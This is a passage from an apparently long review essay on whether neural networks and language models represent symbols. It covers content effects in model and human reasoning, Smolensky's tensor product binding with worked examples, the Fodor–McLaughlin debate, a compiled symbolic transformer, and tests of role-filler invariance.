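In a follow-up, the researchers used six scenarios and changed only the object. When Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly judged that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% judged the same of stew. Ablating the content-sensitive heads again reduced the match the most. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. They don't claim that either lacks abstract representations, and the abstraction-sensitive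 heads suggest that the models have some.

Part of this result follows from the choice of measure. A perfectly abstract component would give the same output for stew as for coffee, so it could not explain why people treat them differently. The experiment is still informative, because the content-sensitive heads could have varied in ways unlike people, and they didn't. But it identifies what makes a model's pattern of successes and errors human-like, which might not be what enables the model to get answers right.

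The scenarios also leave room for interpretation. Someone who reads about a stew and then a stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since stories seldom mention a stove for no reason. On the pattern-matching view, reasoning consists of using background knowledge in this way. A classicist could say that the reader makes a sensible guess about an incomplete story and then draws ordinary inferences from it.

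### The models that matched people less

The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), scored well above the human average but predicted human accuracy less well than weaker models did. Some loss of correlation was inevitable, because a model that is nearly always right makes few errors to compare with people's. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning for the questions that people more often got wrong, so content may still have affected how difficult a problem was for the model, even when it answered correctly.

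Still, these models weaken the broader argument. If neural networks were always swayed by irrelevant content, the best ones would still make mistakes like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan, who could not inspect these models' activations, suggest that the models have learned, possibly through further training after the main phase, to form abstractions that suit the task at hand, without having more abstract representations overall. Even if that is right, a network can learn to avoid most of these errors. The study is better evidence about everyday human reasoning, and about the mid-sized models that make similar errors, than about the limits of neural networks.

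### Old words with new meanings

Another way to measure how much content affects a model is to give familiar signs new meanings. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a word or punctuation mark to each digit and to the plus and equals signs. In one version, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. The correct response was 40896, but a model that followed the words' usual meanings might answer "Paris". The easiest version used meaningless strings of letters, and the versions in between used random words, ordinary statements and longer requests.

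GPT-4o's accuracy fell through these versions, from 94% with meaningless strings to 90%, 82%, 60% and finally 40% with short questions. It always attempted the sum and never gave an answer like "Paris", but it made more mistakes as the words became more meaningful, so their meanings interfered with the calculation itself. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 96% to 40%. But DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 100% to 88%, and OpenAI's o1 made no errors until the last version, where it scored 94%.

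De Leeuw and colleagues take this as evidence that language models don't genuinely reason. The gradual decline in two of the models fits the pattern-matching view, but o1's results are hard to reconcile with such a general conclusion, and all four models are now old. Some of the short questions also contained phrases like "answer in one word", which may have affected the models' replies by acting as instructions about their form.

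Simpler tests suggest that models adopt a new meaning without fully losing the old one. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that defining "letter" as "mouse" raised the probability of "letter" as the next word after "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) adapted the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in green. Wang defined "doctor" as "forest" and measured how strongly models still favoured "hospital", compared with a control that gave the same definition to a word with weak associations. The old meaning interfered on average in each of the 11 models.

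*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides evidence against this view. Researchers gave a reasoning model problems in which the same actions went by different names, and averaged its activations for each action across the names. Partway through a long chain of reasoning, they replaced the original activations with these averages. The model did better with the averages for the right actions than with the same averages shuffled, so it could use a representation of an action that no longer depended on one particular name. The shuffled control was necessary because the model kept reasonable accuracy even when a single vector replaced every action.

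### Competence and performance

Classicists generally reply to evidence from errors by distinguishing *competence*, the knowledge or ability a system has, from *performance*, what it does on a given occasion with limited memory and attention. Someone who gets a multiplication wrong when tired still knows how to multiply. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this distinction to explain why people struggle with deeply nested sentences, and a classicist can also apply it to the example of the stew on the table.

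Studdiford and Lupyan answer that lapses should be sporadic, whereas the errors they found were consistent and predictable. That makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but limits on performance can also produce predictable errors, such as the confusion nearly everyone has with deeply nested sentences. Studdiford and Lupyan also grant that a person who gets the painting wrong can recognize the mistake on reflection, which suggests that the person had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it.

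The same defence can be made for networks, including those that fail when a familiar word appears in a new role. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) recommends judging a network's competence by the structure of its representations instead of its failures on tasks. By that standard, the evidence already looked fairly favourable to networks, though it didn't yet cover logical inference or variable binding.

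A classicist could credit every success to competence and blame every error on performance, and then no behaviour could count against the theory. Experiments inside a network can test this explanation. If irrelevant content interferes with an intact abstract mechanism, disabling the content-sensitive heads should improve the model's answers. Across the 15 models that Studdiford and Lupyan examined, disabling these heads weakened the preference for correct answers more than disabling random heads did. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the competence reply. The effect was modest, and in Gemma 4 12B the comparison with random heads was reversed. Content-sensitive heads may also carry information that any system would need, such as which object the question is about.

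### Symbols as a description of the problem

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a division of labour between symbols and networks, based on a distinction by the vision scientist David Marr. The aerodynamics of lift explains why birds can fly, and their feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it. For the mind, Marr's *computational level* specifies the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The *algorithmic level* specifies the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the *implementation level* covers the physical parts that carry them out.

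Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at the computational level. Grammar, logic and arithmetic describe the problems that people and language models have to solve, while neural networks explain increasingly well how they find approximate solutions. Networks now show many of the behaviours that used to count as evidence for symbols in the mind. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Such behaviour alone therefore can't prove that people use symbols. Symbols remain part of the explanation because the networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which seems critical to their success.

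A description at the computational level doesn't show whether a network keeps roles separate from fillers. Two machines could both add any pair of numbers from 0 to 99, one by looking up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries and the other by adding the columns and carrying. The rules of arithmetic describe what both machines do, but only the second has parts that treat a digit in the tens column the same way whatever the digit is.

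This is compatible with other work by two of the paper's five authors, Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, who have reported symbol-like mechanisms inside networks. The joint paper argues that the traditional behavioural evidence no longer supports symbols at the algorithmic level, and that anyone who places them there needs new evidence, such as a demonstration that networks succeed by implementing symbols. Webb, with Yang and colleagues, offered evidence of this kind a few months before the joint paper appeared, and McCoy did so a year after it, in his work on emergent symbolic structure. Yang and colleagues see their results as partly vindicating Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the networks seem to reason abstractly by developing a form of symbol processing. McCoy and colleagues explicitly go further than the joint paper, arguing that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in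 its training.

Neither group thinks the match with a symbol system is exact. Yang and colleagues' abstract heads retain some information about the particular tokens, which the researchers suggest might explain content effects. If so, a model that answers differently about stew and coffee could have either an imperfect symbol mechanism or none.

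## The approximate-symbol view: structure encoded in vectors

Calling a network's symbol mechanism imperfect requires an account of what such a mechanism could be. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed one in the late 1980s, partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He agreed with them that theories of language and reasoning have to take symbolic structure seriously. But like other connectionists, he thought the mind mostly works by weighing many soft constraints at once and only occasionally by following rules step by step. To combine these positions, he had to show how a vector could encode which filler occupies which role.

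### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives every filler a vector f and every role a vector r. To bind them, the network multiplies each number in f by each number in r. The result, written f ⊗ r, is the *tensor product* of the two vectors. It forms a table, or matrix, with one row for each number in f and one column for each number in r. The code for a whole structure is the sum of its bound pairs:

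S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take "cats chase dogs" and leave out the verb. Let cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). If each inner pair of brackets is a row of the matrix, then

cats ⊗ subject = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]

dogs ⊗ object = [[0, 3], [0, 1]]

"cats chase dogs" = [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

The same steps give [[3, 1], [1, 2]] for "dogs chase cats". The two sentences have different codes, whereas adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both.

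To recover a role's filler, the network multiplies the matrix by the role's vector, an operation called *unbinding*. For the subject of "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for cats. Multiplying by the object vector gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. The network can also recover a role from its filler, but for "dogs chase dogs" it would get the sum of the subject and object vectors, because dogs fills both roles.

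With these role vectors, the first column of the matrix is a slot for the subject and the second is a slot for the object. Many networks of the 1980s used slots like these. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had a separate group of input units for each position in a seven-letter window. Smolensky wanted a more general scheme, in which a role could be a pattern of activity across units that all the roles share.

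### When roles overlap

If the object vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead, dogs ⊗ object is [[1.8, 2.4], [0.6, 0.8]], and the code for "cats chase dogs" becomes [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]]. Multiplying it by the subject vector, (1, 0), now gives (2.8, 2.6). This is cats plus 0.6 times dogs, so the answer contains some of the object as well as the subject.

The leak comes from the similarity of the two roles. In general, when the network unbinds role i with its own vector, the filler of role j intrudes with a relative weight of

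cos θ × |rⱼ| / |rᵢ|

where θ is the angle between the role vectors and |r| is a vector's length. Both vectors here have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, which is the weight of dogs in the answer.

The network can remove the interference by unbinding with a different vector, called the *dual* of the subject vector. The dual must give 1 when multiplied by the subject vector and 0 when multiplied by the object vector. The vector (1, −0.75) does both, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Multiplying the matrix by it gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, which is exactly the vector for cats. Smolensky proved that such duals exist whenever the role vectors in a structure are *linearly independent*, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

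In this scheme, each filler and each role has its own vector, which stays the same in every combination. A network can therefore construct every combination of its fillers and roles, including ones it has never encountered. It makes both "John-as-agent" and "John-as-patient" from the same vector for John, so they are not the unrelated primitives that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to.

This guarantee applies only to the code. A later unit could be weighted to respond only to "dogs" in the object role, so a network with perfect tensor product codes might still lack full filler invariance.

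### Where the scheme breaks down

Exact unbinding fails when roles are linearly dependent. In the earlier example, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we add a verb role with the vector (1, 1), which is the sum of the other two, "chase" as the verb has the same code as "chase" as both subject and object. An unbinding vector that gives 1 for the subject and 0 for the object must also give 1 for the verb, so unbinding the subject returns "cats" plus "chase". A space of N dimensions has room for at most N linearly independent roles, so any three roles in two dimensions have this problem.

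A network can still exceed that limit if it tolerates some error. Smolensky considered role vectors of length 1 that point in random directions. When N is large, the average size of the overlap between two of them is about

√(2 / πN)

or 0.08 for 100 dimensions and 0.008 for 10,000. If the network unbinds with the role vectors themselves, the expected intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 pairs in 100 dimensions, and at about 126 pairs in 10,000. Smolensky considers this estimate very conservative, because intrusions with opposite signs partly cancel. McCoy and colleagues also note that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice even when the roles aren't independent. A set of slots has a sharp limit, since a network with seven slots can't store an eighth letter, while a tensor product code gets gradually noisier.

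Even with independent roles, a network can also confuse sentences if it adds several of them together. "Cats chase dogs" plus "foxes chase hens" has the same code as "cats chase hens" plus "foxes chase dogs", because both sums contain the same four bindings of nouns to roles. This is the binding problem at the level of whole sentences, since the sum doesn't record which bindings belong to the same sentence.

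One remedy is to define roles by context. Smolensky points out that Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, the standard example for the pattern-matching view, can be described as a tensor product code of this kind with some units left out. In its code for "weed", the vowel's role is to stand between "w" and "d". This role depends on the neighbouring fillers, so it isn't an abstract position like "second sound". A network can therefore have a tensor product code and still lack the roles that a linguist or logician would look for.

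The other remedy is to treat each sentence as a filler and bind it to another role, such as "first sentence". This works because a bound structure is itself an array of numbers. But each level of embedding multiplies the size of the code. Our four numbers become eight if the new roles have two dimensions, and real codes would start with thousands.

Compressed variants keep the size constant. In *holographic reduced representations*, which Tony Plate introduced in the 1990s, the network sums the entries of the product matrix along diagonals that wrap around its edges, producing a vector the same length as the originals. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) says that unbinding is then only approximate, and the system has to compare the noisy result with known fillers.

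### Are the parts really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argued that Smolensky had not escaped Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma. They stipulated that one expression is a *classical constituent* of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Nobody can write "cats chase dogs" without writing "cats". But the matrix [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]] doesn't contain the vector for "cats", (1, 2), in either column. The second column is still a scaled-down copy of the vector for "dogs", but if both role vectors had been mixtures, neither column would be a scaled copy of either noun's vector.

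Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that such a vector can represent a sentence's structure but doesn't have that structure. They also argued that if the constituents aren't in the vector, they can't affect anything, so the network's processes can't be sensitive to them. The code then wouldn't satisfy the second of the two claims that define a classical system.

Smolensky agreed that the causes in a network are activations and weights, but held that the same state can be described at two levels. In a 1992 paper on grammar, he treats a mental representation as a pattern of activity at the lower level and as a symbol structure, made of fillers bound to roles, at the higher level. In a 1995 reply to Fodor and McLaughlin, he argued that the symbol structure explains the system's behavior, although it isn't an extra cause alongside the units. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity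 (Continued)*, rejected this as an attempt to claim an explanation without justifying it.

The weak point in Fodor and McLaughlin's argument is the step from "not separately present" to "can't make a difference", as a small calculation shows. Multiplying [[2.8, 2.4], [2.6, 0.8]], the code for "cats chase dogs", on the right by the fixed matrix [[0.6, 0.8], [0.8, −0.6]] gives [[3.6, 0.8], [2.2, 1.6]], the code for "dogs chase cats" with the same overlapping roles. The same multiplication swaps subject and object for any two nouns, including new ones. The network never has to extract either noun, yet the operation is sensitive to roles in every sense that matters for predicting what the network does.

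Chalmers (1990) added experimental evidence in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*. He used Jordan Pollack's method, which trains a network to compress several vectors into one and then restore them. He trained a second network to turn the compressed codes of active sentences into those of passive ones without unpacking the words. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, objected that Fodor and McLaughlin also ignored how the constituents determine the properties of the complex vector. His point applies most clearly when a network builds its code from separate word vectors, as in Smolensky's scheme.

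Aydede points out in *Language of Thought* that Fodor and McLaughlin's claim about causes is empirical, and that they offered little support for it beyond asking how else a process could be sensitive to structure. He thought in the 1990s that the question was still open. For the tensor product code, the multiplication above shows another way for simple operations to be sensitive to structure, but it doesn't show that a network can carry out long inferences this way.

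Fodor and McLaughlin also raised a stronger objection. The same vector is the sum of many different sets of vectors, so the numbers alone don't make "cats as subject plus dogs as object" the correct way to divide it. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that classical systems have the same problem. A classical system divides "Jack loves Jill" into three words instead of "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill" only because of how it is built. This is a good answer, but it means that fitting an equation to a network's vectors isn't enough to identify their constituents. We also have to know which division the rest of the network uses.

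They also returned to what ensures systematicity. Smolensky could wire a network to represent "a loves b" only if it can represent "b loves a", but he could equally wire one to represent "a loves b" only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that this freedom belongs to connectionist networks in general, and that a network with Smolensky's architecture lacks it. He's right about that architecture, which generates every combination of its fillers and roles. But the tensor product scheme doesn't explain how a person or a trained network comes to have such an architecture.

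### Exact only in a limit

Aydede argues that a tensor product network would have a language of thought if it processed structure in the required way, because the classical definition doesn't require parts to sit side by side. On his reading, Smolensky discovered a new kind of classical system. Guarini disagrees, since the network's steps for manipulating vectors don't correspond one-to-one with a classical machine's steps for manipulating expressions.

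The disagreement is partly over the word "implementation". Under Guarini's strict definition, a lower-level system implements a higher-level one only if the higher-level description is a complete and precise account of the steps the system goes through. A Pascal program meets this standard because someone who knows the program can work out what the computer will do without looking at the machine code.

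Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, denies that a symbolic description of the mind could be complete in this way. In his account, the exact laws govern the units, which respond to soft numerical constraints. Many units together can behave almost as if they followed hard rules, but they typically deviate from those rules, and only the unit-level laws explain how. Connectionists compared this with physics, where Newton's laws describe medium-sized objects very well but quantum mechanics gives the exact account.

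One of Smolensky's models answered questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance increases. Its roles were quantities like current and voltage, and its fillers were "increases", "decreases" and "stays constant". The model's connections favoured some combinations of answers over others, but it had no rule for Ohm's law. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it would settle on the answers that the laws of circuits require. If it had to stop early, or if the question contained a contradiction, it would still produce answers that satisfied many of the constraints.

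The symbolic description of the network's processing is therefore exact only under ideal conditions. The tensor product code can be exact when the roles are independent. It becomes approximate when a network packs too many roles into its dimensions, although the overlap between random roles shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The processing and the code approximate a symbol system for different reasons, so evidence that the code is nearly exact wouldn't show that the processing is too.

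Classicists also allow for errors, through the distinction between competence and performance, but they attribute them to something interfering with the mechanism that applies the rule. For Smolensky, the same soft constraints produce both the correct answers and the mistakes, so errors should depend on how similar the vectors are. A network that reads the subject with an overlapping vector, as in the example above, should confuse the subject with the object more often than with a role whose vector is less similar.

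It also explains why Smolensky didn't want networks merely to implement symbolic programs. He thought such a network might be faster and survive hardware faults, but would be as brittle as the program it ran. He hoped to keep the symbolic structure and gain flexibility, for instance by having a network interpret a parsed sentence through many constraints acting in parallel instead of a series of rules. He agreed with the pattern-matching view on this point, but disagreed with its more eliminative supporters because he thought symbolic descriptions capture real structure in the network's states.

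A weakness of the thesis is that "approximately" is vague, since any network resembles some symbol system to some degree. The claim has content only when someone specifies the roles, the fillers and how much error to allow, as McCoy and colleagues have since tried to do for trained networks.

### A transformer that runs symbolic rules

The 1990 scheme was a proposal for how to design networks and predates the transformer by decades, but Dhayalkar interprets attention as a soft form of unbinding, in which a query is a cue for a role, the keys are the stored roles and the values are their fillers. If we leave out the step that turns match scores into weights adding up to one, the two operations are the same. The head's output is then the sum of the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query, which equals the sum of all the products value ⊗ key multiplied by the query.

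Similar keys cause interference, as overlapping roles do. Dhayalkar suggests that attention comes closest to clean unbinding when the keys are nearly at right angles and the head attends to few positions. His paper is a conceptual synthesis, and the interpretation assumes that keys encode roles, not particular words.

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, avoided the need for this assumption by setting the weights directly. They built a transformer that runs symbolic programs written as *production systems*, an architecture that several theories of human thought also use. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. When the symbols in a shared workspace meet the condition, the system can take the action, which changes the workspace's contents.

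Their Production System Language (PSL) allows only very simple productions. A condition can require certain variables to have certain values, and an action can write values into variables. The researchers kept them this simple so that a transformer could carry out each production exactly. Their compilers first translate a PSL program into instructions for an abstract machine whose queries, keys and values are made of symbols, and then translate those instructions into a transformer's numerical weights.

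The test case was a template-filling task. Suppose an example turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the system has to produce "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". It must work out from one example which words belong to the template and which are fillers, then put the new fillers, which can be several words long, in the right places. This is harder than the identity-rule task, where every filler is a single item.

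Ordinary words could help a trained model guess the answer, so Smolensky and colleagues also used templates and fillers made of random strings. They illustrate the problem with a simpler prompt, in which "twice x" becomes "x x" and the system must continue "twice a". A model could answer correctly by using the meaning of "twice". A system that relies only on the template should also answer "a a" when "thrice" or "GBq3" replaces "twice".

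The compiled transformer has filler invariance by design, because the program refers to variables and the same weights carry it out whatever symbols the variables hold. Smolensky and colleagues know what every neuron and connection contributes because they designed the network. They also proved that PSL is *Turing universal*, meaning that with enough memory and time it can express any computation a computer can perform.

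This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks a network of this general kind can't manipulate abstract symbols. It has less bearing on Marcus's argument, which was about learning, since Marcus granted that networks can represent rules. Smolensky and colleagues say their work addresses what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. Their network's attention also makes discrete selections, whereas an ordinary transformer's takes weighted averages.

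The compiled network carries out its program exactly, so by Guarini's definition it implements a symbol system. It is therefore not an example of Smolensky's limit thesis either, and Smolensky had warned that such an arrangement would be brittle. A trained model might contain a less exact version of the same mechanism, or something different. Universality doesn't show which, because a universal system can also run a program that looks up a separate answer for each combination of role and filler. Smolensky and colleagues therefore use their design to generate hypotheses about trained models, and they say it will vindicate symbolic theory only to the extent that researchers find its mechanisms in those models.

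## What a representation must do to count as a symbol

The symbols in the transformer that Smolensky and colleagues compiled are easy to identify because the researchers chose them before setting the weights. Nobody chooses the symbols in a trained network, so researchers need a criterion for finding them that a vector could either pass or fail. Several of the criteria in use determine the result by definition, before any experiment is run.

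Some definitions of a symbol are too broad. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, described symbols as physical patterns that could designate any expression. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a complaint from 1994 that some researchers had made the word meaningless by applying it to anything that designates something. By that standard, Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labelled "A&B" is a symbol too, which leaves no dispute about whether neural networks have symbols.

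### Fodor's five conditions

In a 1998 book, Fodor listed five conditions that he thought any theory of concepts has to meet. He took concepts to be symbols in the mind, so the list also gives requirements for symbols.

1. Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects.
2. They are categories that apply to things in the world, as CAT applies to cats.
3. They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a whole gets its content from its parts.
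4. People learn quite a lot of them.
5. They are public, so different people can have the same concept.

A vector can have causes and effects, trained networks learn nearly everything they represent, and a network that labels photographs responds to things in the world. Fodor's requirement that concepts be public is harder to meet, because it means that two people who share a concept must have tokens of literally the same type. Two networks never have the same units, so comparing them requires some rule for when different vectors count as one type.

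The condition about constituents could exclude most vector codes by definition, depending on what counts as a constituent. Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that a constituent occurs whenever the whole does, which rules out tensor products but not every vector code. In an example from *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, writing the vectors (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.6) end to end forms a longer vector that visibly contains both.

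The same paper points out that rotating a vector space can turn a code with one unit per item into an equivalent distributed code. Rotating the end-to-end vector would also hide its parts, but a later layer with weights adjusted for the rotation could still compute everything it did before. Whether a vector meets Fodor and McLaughlin's stipulation therefore depends on how its numbers are laid out across the units, so no experiment on what a network does with the vector could show that the stipulation is met.

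### Symbols by convention

Santoro and colleagues start from Peirce's three kinds of sign. An icon resembles what it refers to, an index has a physical or temporal connection with it, and a symbol refers to it only by agreement. A flag, for example, stands for a particular country only because people agree that it does. Something is therefore a symbol only for an interpreter who treats it as one. Its physical properties don't matter, so a continuous vector or a tone of voice can be a symbol.

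Santoro and colleagues judge an interpreter by its behaviour. A fluent symbol user adopts existing conventions, invents new ones, understands each symbol in relation to others, changes meanings on purpose, and can explain its reasoning in terms of what the symbols mean. These abilities come in degrees. A symbol user doesn't have to be perfectly systematic, since adults score only 70–90% on some tests of new combinations, even in fairly simple domains.

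This criterion doesn't exclude vectors by definition, but it also doesn't settle whether a network keeps roles separate from fillers. With a small enough vocabulary, a network could adopt conventions using a separate vector for each combination of role and filler. A simple algebra program separates variables from values but can't propose a better notation. Santoro and colleagues deliberately leave the mechanism open. They argue that anyone who thinks a certain kind of representation is essential should show that systems with it behave more competently.

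Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, also treat symbols mainly as tools for communication, which people use internally to describe and guide non-symbolic thinking. They distinguish the neural code for a written word from the code for the concept it refers to. In brain recordings, researchers could decode a word's length 100–150 milliseconds after it appeared, but not after 300 milliseconds. The code for the concept built up until about 450 milliseconds.

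The same distinction applies to fillers. The syllables in "ga ti ga" have no meaning, so a model has to bind a code for the token itself. In "cats chase dogs", it could bind codes for the animals. A network might represent a role the same way across fillers of one kind but not across fillers of the other.

### Three tests of filler invariance

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues define role-filler independence to mean that a role stays the same when its filler changes, and a filler stays the same when its role changes. The role of agent is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and John is the same constituent whether he loves or is loved. Having discrete parts is not enough. An unordered set has them but has no roles, and "green" might be a separate part of both "green apple" and "green pen" while meaning something slightly different in each. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues doubt that all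 six of their marks are necessary for a language of thought, but role-filler independence is the mark that matters most for whether learned roles are separate from their fillers.

To test whether a network represents roles in the same way for all fillers, let h(r, f) be its activation when filler f occupies role r. If the network does this, three things should hold.

- *Transfer:* a readout that identifies the role, fitted on some fillers, also works on others.
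- *Constant difference:* h(r₁, f) − h(r₂, f) is the same vector for every f.
- *Exchange:* replacing the part of the activation that carries the role changes the network's output as the new role demands, including for new fillers.

Suppose a network has two roles, A and B, and two fillers, cat and dog. An additive code uses two units for the role and two for the filler. A pair code uses one unit for each of the four role-filler combinations.

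| | Additive code | Pair code |
|---|---|---|
| A-cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B-cat | (0, 1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| A-dog | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| B-dog | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. With the weights (1, −1, 0, 0), A-cat scores 1 and B-cat scores −1 in both codes, so a researcher who looked only at cat would see no difference between the codes. The same readout gives 1 for A-dog and −1 for B-dog in the additive code, but 0 for both in the pair code.

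The pair code still contains the role of dog. A probe with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) identifies the role correctly in all four cases, so a probe fitted on every combination would succeed with either code. Distinguishing the two codes requires testing a probe on a filler it wasn't fitted on.

In the additive code, the difference between A and B is (1, −1, 0, 0) for both fillers. In the pair code, it's (1, −1, 0, 0) for cat and (0, 0, 1, −1) for dog, which are at right angles. Adding the difference measured on cat to B-dog gives (1, 0, 0, 2) in the additive code, which is the code for A-dog. In the pair code, it gives (1, −1, 0, 1), which isn't the code for anything.

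A constant difference between the roles doesn't guarantee that a readout that works for one filler will work for another. The weights (1, −1, 1, 0) also separate the roles for cat in the additive code, with scores of 3 and 1 and a dividing line at 2. For dog the scores are 1 and −1, so the readout assigns both to role B. The data for cat alone can't rule out such a readout, which is a reason to fit probes on many fillers. The exchange test checks the network's later processing as well as the code.

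Each test has a graded version. Researchers can measure a readout's accuracy on new fillers, the cosine of the angle between the difference vectors, or the share of exchanges that produce the right output. The cosine is 1 for the additive code and 0 for the pair code, and a trained network's cosine can fall anywhere in between.

### Why tensor products fail two of the tests

The pair code is a tensor product code in which each role and each filler has a single unit of its own. Smolensky noted that such fully local versions of his scheme reduce to codes that connectionists already used. More generally, the difference between two roles in a tensor product code is

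f ⊗ r₁ − f ⊗ r₂ = f ⊗ (r₁ − r₂)

which depends on the filler. With the earlier vectors cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the differences for the two nouns have a cosine of 0.71. That is also the cosine between the vectors for cats and dogs themselves. If a readout uses the difference for cats as its weights, it works for dogs only because the two nouns have similar vectors. For a noun at right angles to cats, such as (2, −1), it would score 0 in either role.

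Martin and Doumas (2019) object in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* that binding by multiplication doesn't keep a role independent of its filler, because the similarity between two bound codes depends on the fillers. They argue that a brain that bound parts this way couldn't achieve human compositionality. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also hold that tensor products lose role-filler independence, because the products don't preserve the identity of the original elements.

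Both objections are right about the bound vector, but they don't account for what a network can do with it. A tensor product code can pass the exchange test if the network exchanges roles by multiplication instead of addition, because one fixed multiplication swaps subject and object for any two nouns.

Whether a network can learn to do this for new fillers depends on how it codes them. If it learns a linear operation from cats = (1, 2) and dogs = (3, 1), the operation extends to every noun whose vector is a mixture of those two. In the pair code, a third noun has its own units, so its vector is not a mixture of the vectors for cats and dogs, and the operation does not extend to it. Marcus's networks had this problem with the digit that never changed.

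The additive code has perfect filler invariance, but it fails to bind as soon as two items share a vector. A-cat plus B-dog is (1, 1, 2, 2), and so is A-dog plus B-cat, whereas the pair code gives two different sums. This weakness matters less for a transformer, which has a separate vector for each position, than for a network with a single memory vector.

### Readable but not invariant

Neuroscientists already use graded versions of the transfer and difference tests. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned when to release a button after seeing one of four images. The correct responses and rewards switched without warning between two contexts, so the monkeys had to keep track of which context they were in.

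After an image appeared, a linear readout could identify the context from neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but it did no better than chance when fitted on some conditions and tested on others. In the anterior cingulate cortex, during an interval almost entirely before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, but accuracy on held-out conditions was about 80%. A conventional probe would not have distinguished the two codes. Timing mattered as well as brain area, because once the image had appeared, the readout from the cingulate cortex barely generalized to held-out conditions either.

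Bernardi and colleagues found the same contrast in an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A readout could recover all 35 divisions from the last hidden layer, but it generalized to digits it hadn't seen only for the two that the network had to report. Ordinary training had produced invariance for the variables the task required.

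They also showed that a code can be highly invariant and still distinguish combinations. In a purely additive code, no linear readout can put A-cat and B-dog in one group and A-dog and B-cat in the other, because the two pairs have the same sum. If the four points move somewhat out of this arrangement, a readout can separate the two groups while the transfer score stays high, so a small departure from perfect invariance can be useful to a network.

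It's less clear how much invariance mattered for the monkeys' behaviour. Transfer accuracy for the context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when the monkeys made mistakes, a significant drop in all three brain areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points, but that measure varied too much for the drop to be significant. The two declines are too similar to show that losing invariance in particular caused the mistakes.

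Two codes can be systematically related even when a readout fitted to one scores poorly on the other. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers fitted a readout to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. It scored 0.73 for the position of the prey the person was chasing and 0.32 for the other prey, where guessing would give 0.5. The second score is reliably below chance, so the readout tended to reverse left and right. A later stage that used the same readout for the person's own position and the other prey's would therefore have tended to get the prey's side wrong.

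### Unit tests for concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns several of Fodor's conditions into tests like the ones programmers write to check that each part of a program does what it should. It leaves out the condition about learning, since hardly anyone doubts that modern networks learn their concepts.

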